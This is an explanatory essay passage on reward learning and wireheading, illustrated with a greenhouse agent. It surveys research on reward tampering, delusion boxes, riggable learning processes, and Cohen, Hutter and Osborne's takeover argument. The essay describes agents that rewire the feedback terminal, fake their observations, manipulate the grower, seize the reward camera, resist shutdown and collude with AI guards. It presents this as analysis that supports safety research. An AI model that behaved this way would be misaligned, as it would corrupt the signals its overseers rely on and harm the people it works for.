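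This method gives the evaluator a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody carries in their head. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a simpler description. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and care about each feature by a certain amount, its weight. Then

true value = the sum of (actual strength of each feature × its weight)

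rating = the sum of (believed strength of each feature × its weight)

The agent needs to learn the weights, which are the same in both lines. For the robot hand, the believed strength of "the ball is in the hand" is 1 and the actual strength is 0. The good rating is therefore evidence that the rater values grasping, even though the agent can detect that it hasn't grasped the ball.

Lang and Forré use an example about computer code to show when this is enough. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes that a hole is present, the ratings don't depend on the weight of security holes. The agent can't even rule out that the evaluator likes them. The evaluator then rates a fifth piece and notices its security hole. The evaluator believes that this piece is valid code with a hole and that the earlier one is valid code without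 one. If the fifth piece is rated −4 and the earlier one 1, the weight of a security hole must be −5. The agent can then mark down the earlier piece as well, although the evaluator still thinks it is fine.

Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator's beliefs *complete* when any change to the weights that would alter the true value of some outcome would also alter at least one rating. The ambiguity then disappears. A model is complete if every combination of features that could really occur can be produced by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the evaluator has believed in. Background knowledge can make up for missing ratings. In another of their examples, an agent learns what stories a child likes from four features, and normally needs the child's ratings of four suitable stories. If the child is already known to dislike moral lessons exactly as much as she likes scary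 scenes, three ratings are enough.

The evaluator can therefore make many mistakes, but must recognise each kind of problem at least sometimes. If a grower can't tell spider mite damage from thirst, their ratings alone will never show how bad spider mites are.

The agent also has to know what the evaluator believes, which is a demanding requirement. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of those beliefs is enough, provided that it is complete and can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model, perhaps by prompting that model to consider the material as a typical evaluator would, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They haven't tested the idea, and they note that a model can imitate a person's answers without representing the person's beliefs internally. Until someone tests it, making things easier to see,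 as OpenAI did, looks like the safer remedy where it is possible.

### Means and ends

People also choose things for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

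The usual way of learning from comparisons makes systematic errors because it assumes that people judge a clip only by adding up the rewards inside it, when they also consider how things stand at the end. A clip of the agent filling seed trays looks good to the grower because of the tomatoes that will follow. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where people judge this way and compare single steps from the same starting point. If the comparisons link all the possible states, the agent mistakes the whole future benefit of a state for the reward for being there. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of actual reward and future benefit.

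Even a slight mixture can do great damage. In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state worth 0 until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can move to a goal worth a large amount before returning to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance to leave the ordinary state comes up about once in 50 steps. A full cycle takes 52 steps on average and earns 99, or 1.9 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full cycle earns about 2 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there for good, and the person loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

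For the greenhouse, the intermediate state would be filling seed trays. The harvest comes once a season, but the agent can fill trays every day. Marklund and colleagues found a real case in other researchers' earlier experiment, where an agent learned the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high at that point.

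Their proof that the agent ends up with the worst possible result covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever the goal is valuable but rarely available, and a step towards it that is undesirable in itself is always available. Typed language has an advantage over comparisons here, because "fill the trays so that we can sow in March" includes the purpose. But the grower would have to remember to mention it, and people tend to leave out purposes that seem obvious.

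### Learning the label

An agent could have a good model of the sender and still misunderstand what the messages are about. *Stable Pointers to Value II* illustrates this with a system that learns to build bridges from labelled examples. If the system learns from camera images, a film of a bridge played in front of the camera counts as success. Demski therefore considers a system that first learns a model of the physical world, and then learns which situations in that model people have labelled as building a bridge. This system could reject the film because nobody has built a bridge.

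But the labelling also takes place in the physical world, so the model includes it. Another hypothesis is therefore that "building a bridge" means any situation that people recorded and labelled as building a bridge. This hypothesis fits every example perfectly because it refers to the labels themselves. The intended meaning fits equally well only if the labellers never make a mistake.

Bayes' rule shows how much worse the intended meaning does than its rival when some labels are wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 10 of them wrong. The rival predicts every label with certainty, including the 10 wrong ones. The intended meaning, combined with a 1 per cent error rate, gives those labels a probability of 0.99^990 × 0.01^10, or about 5 × 10^(−25). To end up more probable than the rival, the intended meaning would need a prior more than about 2 × 10^24 times as high. It might have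 such a prior if it is much simpler than the rival, but this isn't guaranteed.

Extra negative examples can rule out the film of the bridge, because people can label such films as failures. Ruling out the rival would take a situation that people had labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge, so extra examples can't do it. The terminal has the same problem, since "what the grower wants" always competes with "what the terminal reports that the grower wants".

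Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases. For example, the agent could describe a world without people, where a flood has left a tree trunk across a stream, and ask whether the trunk is a bridge. Nobody in that world labels anything, so the rival predicts a no. If the person says yes, the rival has finally made a wrong prediction. Similar questions help distinguish means from ends. The agent could ask whether the grower would still want full seed trays if nothing would ever grow in them.

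This helps but doesn't settle the matter, because the person's answer is itself a new label in the real world. A modified rival, in which a bridge is anything whose *description* people have labelled as a bridge, fits both the imaginary cases and the real ones. This rival is more roundabout, so a preference for simple hypotheses should count against it more heavily than against the original, and that may be enough in practice. Imaginary cases also don't help separate preferences from mistakes, because answering a question is one more piece of behaviour.

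*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a system that asks such questions by inventing sequences of behaviour for a person to label. It updates its reward model until the person is satisfied. It chooses each sequence by adding a score for how informative the answer would be to a score for how realistic the sequence is. The sequences can be incomprehensible to the person if realism gets no weight, and the system may never reach the interesting cases if realism gets too much. Worlds without people are very far from ordinary experience, so the cases that would count most against the rival are also among the hardest to ask about.

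Demski sees the need for explanations as a serious problem in its own right. If the agent models a greenhouse as flows of heat and water, it has to turn an imaginary greenhouse into a scene the grower can picture, and the grower can't independently check that the scene matches the agent's representation.

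## Maximising the signal or what it stands for

An agent can interpret the grower's messages correctly and still do serious harm, because what it tries to bring about also depends on its decision rule, the formula it uses to compare possible actions. Two very different rules can run on the same terminal with the same model of the grower. A *reward maximiser* predicts the signal it will receive and acts to make that signal as high as possible. An *observation-utility agent* judges possible futures using its current utility function, or its current beliefs about that function.

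### Two agents on one terminal

Let h be a complete possible history, containing all the agent's actions and observations, and let P(h | a) be the probability of that history if the agent takes action a now. The reward maximiser chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) × (the sum of the rewards in h)

The observation-utility agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

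Both sums run over all possible histories, and U is the utility function the agent has at the moment of choosing.

Suppose a short program on the greenhouse computer scores each night, giving 1 if the temperature stayed above 5 °C and 0 if it didn't. A reward maximiser receives the program's output as its reward. Once it learns how the computer works, it can edit the program to output 1 every night, whatever happens to the plants. An observation-utility agent contains the program and uses it to score each night it simulates. If it simulates editing the program and leaving the heater off, the temperature falls below 5 °C and the current program gives that night 0, regardless of what the edited program would output.

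A reward maximiser has an incentive to hack whatever supplies its rewards. Its goal is in effect to maximise "whatever number the scoring program gives", and an edited program fits that description as well as the original. Demski calls this incentive the *easy problem of wireheading*. It is easy because changing the agent's decision rule removes it. Punishing a reward maximiser for tampering is much less reliable because, as *Stable Pointers to Value II* points out, the agent keeps getting smarter while the reward circuit stays the same.

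The new rule has a small drawback. A utility function has to give a value to every history, but Wyeth and Hutter note that some of an agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. One can interpret this as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next, and the two interpretations lead to different ways of calculating expected utility.

### Dewey's value learners

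Designers can't write down U in advance. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed a rule for an agent that is uncertain of its utility function, which he called a *value learner*. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything in the history h.

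The agent therefore judges each future by what it would believe about its goal at the end of that future. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the reason with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. The drone can find out which for a small penalty. If it scored its plans by its current even split between the two goals, either destination would look half right whatever it discovered, so finding out would seem pointless. Under Dewey's rule, the drone gets full credit for delivering to the place it will by then know is correct. The function P(U | h) stays fixed throughout. The agent already has this function, which specifies what each possible history would be evidence for.

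Both agents can now rewire the terminal so that it always returns yes. As before, heating tonight is worth +10 to a crop-minded grower and −15 to a bill-minded one, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. It can ask "Shall I heat tonight?" A crop-minded grower answers yes with probability 0.8, and a bill-minded one with probability 0.2. The reward maximiser counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0.

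| | Ask honestly | Rewire the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (expected signal) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value learner (expected utility) | 2.5 | 0 |

The reward maximiser rewires the terminal. For the value learner, an honest yes raises the probability of "crop-minded" to 0.8, which makes heating worth 5. After an honest no, it leaves the heater off, which is worth 0. Each answer has a probability of 0.5, so asking is worth 2.5. A rewired terminal would show yes for any grower, so the answer would leave the probability at 0.5 and heating would be worth −2.5. The value learner would then leave the heater off, so rewiring is worth 0 to it, less than asking.

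This good behaviour comes entirely from P(U | h). Suppose the designers wrote a cruder version, in which a yes on the terminal raises the probability of "crop-minded" to 0.8 however the yes got there. Rewiring now guarantees a yes, and the agent expects 5 from heating afterwards, twice what it expects from asking honestly. So the value learner rewires too, and nothing in Dewey's formula prevents it. The bracketed sum is a single number for each history, so, as the essay observes, a value learner is an agent with a single, more complicated utility function. Uncertainty about the goal protects the terminal only if the agent's learning rule doesn't count a message the agent forged as evidence about the goal.

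Value learners are also hard to approximate well. The ideal agent looks ahead to the end of its history, but a real one can look only so far. Suppose the greenhouse agent plans 90 days ahead, so tonight's plan ends on 31 March. Tomorrow it will also care about 1 April and may save some gas for that day. Tonight it sees that gas as wasted, so it has a reason to alter itself to keep caring only about the days up to 31 March. This is frustrating, according to the essay, because the attractive properties of value learners belong to a version that nobody can compute.

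### The delusion box

An observation-utility agent has no reason to edit the program that scores its performance each night, but that program relies on a thermometer. If the agent puts a candle under the thermometer, the unedited program will give the resulting readings a high score.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility in general form using a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program, d. The world produces an observation, the box applies d to it, and the agent receives the result. The box initially passes observations through unchanged.

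Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. The reward maximiser would use it to set its reward to the maximum of 1. They also show how confident it must be that the box exists. Let P be that probability and r the average reward from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even if it would earn the full reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1 / (2 − r), and possibly sooner. An agent that earns more from honest work needs stronger evidence before it cheats. The threshold is two-thirds if r is 0.5 and about 91 per cent if r is 0.9. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued something similar about AIXI, which he expected to find ways of controlling its own reward channel.

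An agent with a goal would use the box as well, if its utility depends only on its observations. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step taken. If faking the right observations takes 3 steps and earning them takes 10, faking is worth trying once the agent assigns the box a probability above 2^(3−10), or about 0.8 per cent. A third agent, rewarded for predicting its inputs, would use the box to make them monotonous and so easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would leave the box alone, because observations it programs itself contain no new information about the world. That agent is of little use to a grower who wants tomatoes, because it pursues knowledge instead.

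The deluded reward maximiser can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. Those observations are still useful to it if the world can overwrite its code, a possibility Ring and Orseau also consider. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the agent is a simpleton program that always receives a reward of 0, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive.

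Bill Hibbard's answer to the delusion box is to define utility over a model of the world, which the agent infers from its observations and actions. If the agent has put a candle under the thermometer, its model contains a cold greenhouse with a misleading reading, and the utility function gives a cold greenhouse a low value. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares this with Hibbard's own reasons for not becoming a meth addict. His model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

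The agent needs an accurate model for this to work. Hibbard replies that agents with bad models will fail in much simpler ways, as a man might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair with a pistol. Such crude mistakes tend to get noticed, but an agent whose model wrongly represents the greenhouse as warm believes it has succeeded and has no reason to check again. Demski therefore regards Hibbard's method as a solution to an easy version of the delusion box, and leaves open how to protect an agent whose model is imperfect. Even with a perfect model, designers still have to specify which part of it the goal refers to, and the labelled bridges left that ambiguous.

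### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that that ambiguity can lead to catastrophe. It considers an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations, and finds that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to show that they are pleased with something, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself.

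In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets up his argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number is always a correct measure of how good the world is, so the designers don't have to work out how to measure this themselves. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with a *distal* model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a *proximal* model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. Both models fit every reward so far, as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

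The argument makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent and its situation:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some way of taking control probably exists.
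6. It can beat less capable opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the two models, for example by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it discards the distal model. The test will always favour the proximal model, because the agent's reward is the number the camera reads.

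Some invented figures show how much the agent's decision depends on these assumptions. Suppose honest behaviour earns 0.6 per step, the agent gives up one step's reward to run a test, and control of the camera would earn 1 per step from then on. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability p and has T steps left, it gains about p × 0.4 × (T − 1) by testing and loses 0.6. With p = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the gain is about 400, so the agent runs the test. With only 5 steps left, the gain is 0.16, so it doesn't. It also doesn't test if p is one in a billion, even with 10,000 steps left.

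Under the last two assumptions, tampering leads to disaster. Taping a 1 over the lens earns high reward only until someone takes the tape off, so the agent would also have to stop people from interfering. It can always use more energy and more defences to make its reward a little safer, for example by guarding against a comet, as Cohen mentions. An agent that can raise its chance of full reward over the next million years from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent will do so, because nothing in its objective penalises the effort. People need some of that energy to grow food. Writing about the paper for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

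### Which assumptions are in dispute

Cohen doesn't treat all six assumptions as certain. The second can fail by design, as it does for a theoretical agent Cohen has built. The third fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a planet, a computer and a simulated board, so the program would have no reason to test the more complex one. But an agent that already needs a detailed understanding of cameras and computers can add the proximal model with little extra complexity. The fourth fails for a *myopic* agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, though the tasks for which people would most want such a powerful agent tend to be long.

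One interviewer suggested teaching the agent that covered-up readings don't count. Cohen replied that people would have to do this by some physical means, such as a button that cancels a reward. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is longer but still fits. Enough complications of this kind might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like people to find out whether that is feasible.

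Another objection, to the fifth assumption, is that large groups of capable people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen accepts that it would be hard, but doubts that an agent too weak to succeed would try anything visible, since people would switch it off. If so, years of good behaviour from weaker agents would be little evidence of how stronger ones would behave. Using other AI systems as guards doesn't reassure Cohen either. If the guards are also reward maximisers, the strongest agent can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse.

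The most contested step is the move from the first assumption to a motive. An agent might understand where its reward comes from without caring about the reward, and whether trained networks end up as reward maximisers is a separate, partly empirical question. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to use the score to learn what counts as success, so it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. That seems right, but a player who uses the score to learn the rules needn't want a score that comes from cheating.

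The sheet of paper refutes the distal model only for an agent that takes the reward it received to be, by definition, the thing to maximise. A value learner could receive the 1 and infer that there is paper in front of the lens. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) similarly proposes that, for natural minds, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind is trying to obtain. A manufactured signal is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. A rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because that would mean deceiving itself about the quantity it is trying to obtain.

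That answers part of the argument. De Font-Reaulx's guarantee that such an agent converges on the right values holds only if its model is well specified and its evidence isn't systematically misleading. If healthy eating is what matters but the signal tracks sugar, the agent never learns the right values. The agent also has to start with the right candidates for what the signal is evidence of. In the terminal example, the value learner behaved well partly because its list contained only growers who care about the crop and growers who care about the bill. A third candidate could be that a yes is worth 10 in itself, heating is worth nothing, and an honest question gets a yes half the time. Rewiring becomes the better option once the agent gives this candidate a probability above one-third. Cohen and colleagues hold that no observation can refute it. If they are right, the agent's choice depends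 on how much probability the candidate starts with, and designers don't yet know how to set that for an agent that generates its own hypotheses.

### When the thing to satisfy is a person

The easy problem has a clean solution because the scoring program is software, so the agent can keep the present version and run it on any future it considers, which it can't do with the grower. The *hard problem of wireheading*, as Demski calls it, is how to build an agent that wants to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy. An agent that plans to please the grower needs a definition of how much the grower likes a plan, and *Stable Pointers to Value II* warns that such definitions can usually be manipulated, often to the point of wireheading.

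Suppose the agent defines success as the grower's satisfaction in March. It predicts that careful heating would lead to a satisfaction of 8 out of 10, and that spending the winter persuading the grower that half-dead tomatoes are normal for the time of year would lead to 9. The agent correctly judges both plans by its present utility function and chooses persuasion. It does not tamper with the terminal, and the praise the grower types in March will be sincere.

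An agent could judge each plan by what today's grower would think of it, since today's grower would object to being manipulated. But today's grower doesn't know what the winter will bring, and might change their mind for good reasons, such as reading about a new blight. An agent tied to today's opinions would disregard that change too. To distinguish a good change of mind from a manufactured one, the agent needs a standard that the grower has never supplied. Approval-directed agents, which seek a person's approval of each action, are one attempt to avoid needing such a standard.

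*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing any design by asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would have positive expected utility for the agent. The essay applies this test to an agent whose only job is to flag pictures of the digit 9. People's corrections update its utility function, and its actions might influence those people. If the agent scores actions by the utility function it expects to have later, it may gain by pressing the button, even though its job is trivial.

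An agent can pass the test by planning with a model in which its actions can't affect the corrections it will receive, even if that model is false. The agent would still want to learn, because it expects the corrections to be informative, but it would see no advantage in changing them. The essay calls this a strange sort of doublethink, since the agent may know that it can influence people.

### An imagined society that sets the goal

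Demski gives an example in which the hard problem appears even though nobody can change the definition of the goal. Suppose designers build an agent to follow coherent extrapolated volition, which means doing whatever an imaginary version of human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. Because this society exists only as a thought experiment, the agent has no terminal to rewire or person to flatter.

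The agent can't simulate a whole society, so it has to estimate the society's verdict, much as someone might estimate a distant digit of pi that they have no time to calculate. Demski calls this being *logically uncertain* of the utility function. Now suppose the imagined society realises that it is a thought experiment whose decisions will guide the real world. To decide well, it builds a simulation of the real world that contains an exact copy of the agent. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of the society's deliberations.

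The agent and its copy run the same program, so whatever the agent decides, the copy decides too. If the agent adopts the policy of breaking out and making the society demand something trivial, the society will demand it, and the agent's goal becomes trivial to achieve. The agent has then manipulated its goal much as the reward maximiser manipulated the scoring program, but without changing its own code.

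The premises are far-fetched, and designers could try to specify a society that never builds such copies, but Demski would rather not have an agent's safety depend on what the people in the example happen to do. The uncertainty is less far-fetched, because even an agent that knew every detail of the grower's preferences might find the grower's considered judgement too hard to compute and have to estimate it.

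Demski tentatively suggests that the agent ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of the goal and count only their effects on the real world. This resembles causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence of, so it would credit the agent with its copy's decision. Demski suspects that this picture is too neat and probably wrong somewhere. The approach works in the example because the society that sets the goal is outside the world the agent acts on. The grower, however, is inside that world, so an agent that heats the greenhouse, pays for the gas and answers questions can't do its job without affecting the person whose wishes define the job.

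## Steering what will be learned

The greenhouse agent affects the grower whenever it does its job, so designers can't forbid all influence on the grower. They need a test that distinguishes learning what the grower wants from determining it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two such tests. "Online" means that the agent keeps learning its reward function while acting on what it has learned so far.

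Designers could avoid the difficulty by finishing the learning before the agent starts work, but then the agent couldn't learn from the answers to any questions it asked later. A page on Arbital, a website that explains ideas from alignment research, says one reason to mix learning and acting is that we would like AI systems to query their users when they are uncertain.

### Reward-learning processes

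A *reward-learning process*, ρ, is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R, given a complete history h:

P(R | h, ρ)

Here each R gives a single number to a whole history. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(h | π) × [ Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R(h) ]

The outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over reward functions. The agent therefore scores each future by the goal it would have at the end of that future, as Dewey's value learners do.

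This definition is broad enough to include rules that nobody would call learning. Suppose someone tosses a coin onto the greenhouse bench, and the agent should care about the crop if the coin shows heads at noon and about the bill if it shows tails. The same formula describes an agent that learns its goal by only looking at the coin and one that chooses its goal by turning the coin over.

Some rules that sound careful have the same fault. Suppose two people use the terminal, and the agent must obey the owner once it is 99 per cent sure who the owner is. If the agent expects the likely owner to ask for something difficult, it may do better by staying only 98 per cent sure.

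### One rule, three classes

In the paper's main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is the easier goal, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor one gives 1, whichever parent the child asks. An *environment*, μ, fully describes how the world responds to the agent's actions. This example has four environments, because each parent may answer "banker" or "doctor".

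A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. To state this exactly, let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, each weighted by its probability:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R

For an agent evenly torn between the careers, e(h) is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history g, the sum

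Σ P(h | g, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. If the choice of policy changes the sum, the process is *riggable*.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in. Formally, there has to be a rule η that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, such that for every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | h)

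The sum runs over environments, and P(μ | h) is the agent's ordinary Bayesian belief about which one is real.

The child follows the same rule throughout, but its class depends on the child's prior over the four environments:

| What the child believes beforehand | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
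| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, there is already a fact about which career they favour, and asking either of them reveals it. A child who is certain that the parents disagree learns nothing by asking, but chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, and asks the mother because that yields 10 rather than 1.

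When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the child cannot make "banker" more probable, but no rule η fits. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain about banking, even though the father might have said "doctor". So η must make banking correct in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires η to make medicine correct in that same environment. In effect, the choice of parent determines the career in that environment, although the child doesn't know in advance which career each choice will lead to.

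Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested an analogy with treatment effects. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, though it affects each of them. Unriggability is like having no average effect, and uninfluenceability is like having no effect on anyone. Asking the father instead of the mother changes the career in both environments where they disagree, but in opposite directions, so the changes cancel.

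They cancel only if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely. The essay *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that this balance is fragile. Suppose the undecided child reads the father's diary and becomes certain that he will say "doctor". The mother's answer is still open, so asking her is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, while asking him is worth 1. The process has become riggable even though the information was true. If the parents had agreed beforehand, the diary would have revealed both answers, and the child would have had no reason to prefer asking either parent.

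A new ability can have the same effect as new information. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that is rewarded for admitting entitled users to the private part of a forum and recognises them by a password. The bot can ask users for passwords and check them without controlling what it learns. If it can also send users arbitrary messages, it has an incentive to tell them the password while nominally asking for it.

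### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If we substitute the definition of η into the sum that must stay constant, the policy drops out, leaving only the agent's current beliefs about which environment it is in and what η assigns to each possible environment. The agent's actions can determine which facts it discovers, but not which environment it is in.

The converse holds in a weaker sense. For every unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after each history, so the two have the same best policies. The construction may need a larger set of environments than the original, but the set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

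The essay on unriggability illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Whichever parent the child asks, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. A child who asks only once can't tell this story from the one with two independent parents, because each answer has the same probability in both. But in the ghost story there is a fact to learn, namely the ghost's opinion, and reading the ghost's diary would do no harm.

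Armstrong and colleagues also give an equivalent without a ghost, which keeps the original four environments but assigns stranger goals. Where both parents say "banker", the correct reward function becomes one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. Where they disagree, it is half the banker function plus half the doctor function. Averaging the two gives exactly the banker function, as required when the child hears "banker" from the mother. However, the first function includes a penalty for medicine, which neither parent asked for. The equivalence is one of behaviour, so designers can infer little from it about whether the goal came from a sensible source.

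Riggable processes can fail in a way that unriggable ones can't. A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate reward function. For example, suppose the child is certain that the parents disagree, and that asking the mother now costs 1 whichever career is right:

| | Banker function | Doctor function | What the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|
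| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9, because she will say "banker" |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1, because he will say "doctor" |

Asking the father is better by either standard. But the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty when it maximises the value of that process. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some *relabelling* would make the best policy do so. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others but keeps the histories, their probabilities and the structure of the learning rule. A riggable agent won't necessarily sacrifice reward this way, because its actual goals might give it no reason to. But designers can't certify a riggable rule as safe with one set of goals and then assume it will be safe with others.

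### An unriggable process that gets reversed

A chess example shows that unriggability doesn't prevent manipulation. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black. If it plays white, its reward is 1 when white wins and 0 otherwise. If it plays black, these rewards are reversed. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions, but the coin toss still determines which side it plays.

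With or without the swap, the agent has a probability of 1/2 of ending up with the function that rewards a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is always rewarded for its own defeat, and losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning it. The agent therefore swaps, which breaks the connection between the side it plays and the side it is supposed to help.

If the greenhouse agent thinks the grower is equally likely to care about the crop or the bill, it could also toss a coin to choose its goal instead of asking. Each goal still has a probability of 1/2, so the average stays the same, but the grower doesn't influence the choice. An agent might do this if asking questions reduces its reward.

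The converse theorem also applies to the chess player, so some uninfluenceable process leads to exactly the same behaviour, provided the agent's hypotheses include environments in which the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent chose the swap. Uninfluenceability is a useful guarantee only if designers would recognise the environments as possible and η picks out the facts they meant.

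### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated four-by-three board. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money is directly north and a stethoscope is directly south. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that hasn't asked anyone remains evenly split between the two functions.

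The experiment used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to, and ran it 1,000 times for each set-up. The standard agent followed the child's rule. The comparison agent took the correct career to be whichever one the mother would name, and the experimenters judged both agents by that career. The table gives the values of the best policies:

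| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | True reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
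| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, the standard agent could predict the mother's answer perfectly. But its rule counted only an answer it had heard, so it took five turns to make a trip that should have taken one. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so this is another case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

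When both parents would say "doctor", asking either of them would have committed the standard agent to the doctor function, under which it could earn at most 1. It asked neither, so it kept half its weight on the banker function and counted half of the 10 for the money. But the doctor function was correct, and under it the trip to the money earned nothing and lost 0.1.

In the third set-up, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer. It earned 5.2 on average when the parents agreed, but lost 0.3 when they disagreed because it pursued the wrong career, so its overall average was 2.45. The comparison agent walked further to ask the mother and averaged 5.0.

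The last comparison depends on the experimenters' choice of the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent's policy would have been correct and worth 5.2. The refusal to ask is more telling, because both parents would have given the same answer and the agent could have predicted that answer. All four cases come from a tiny world built to match the theory, so they illustrate the definitions but don't measure how often a trained system would behave this way.

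### What would have been written

The comparison agent is an example of a general method for making any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope that contains a description of a reward function. An agent could receive any of these instructions:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour's time.
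- Maximise the reward that someone would have written in the envelope in an hour's time if we had never turned you on.

An agent can't change what someone wrote an hour ago, but it can easily change what will be in the envelope in an hour by writing its own note. Under the last instruction, it can still write a note but gains nothing by doing so, because the note contains no information about what the envelope would have held if the agent hadn't written it.

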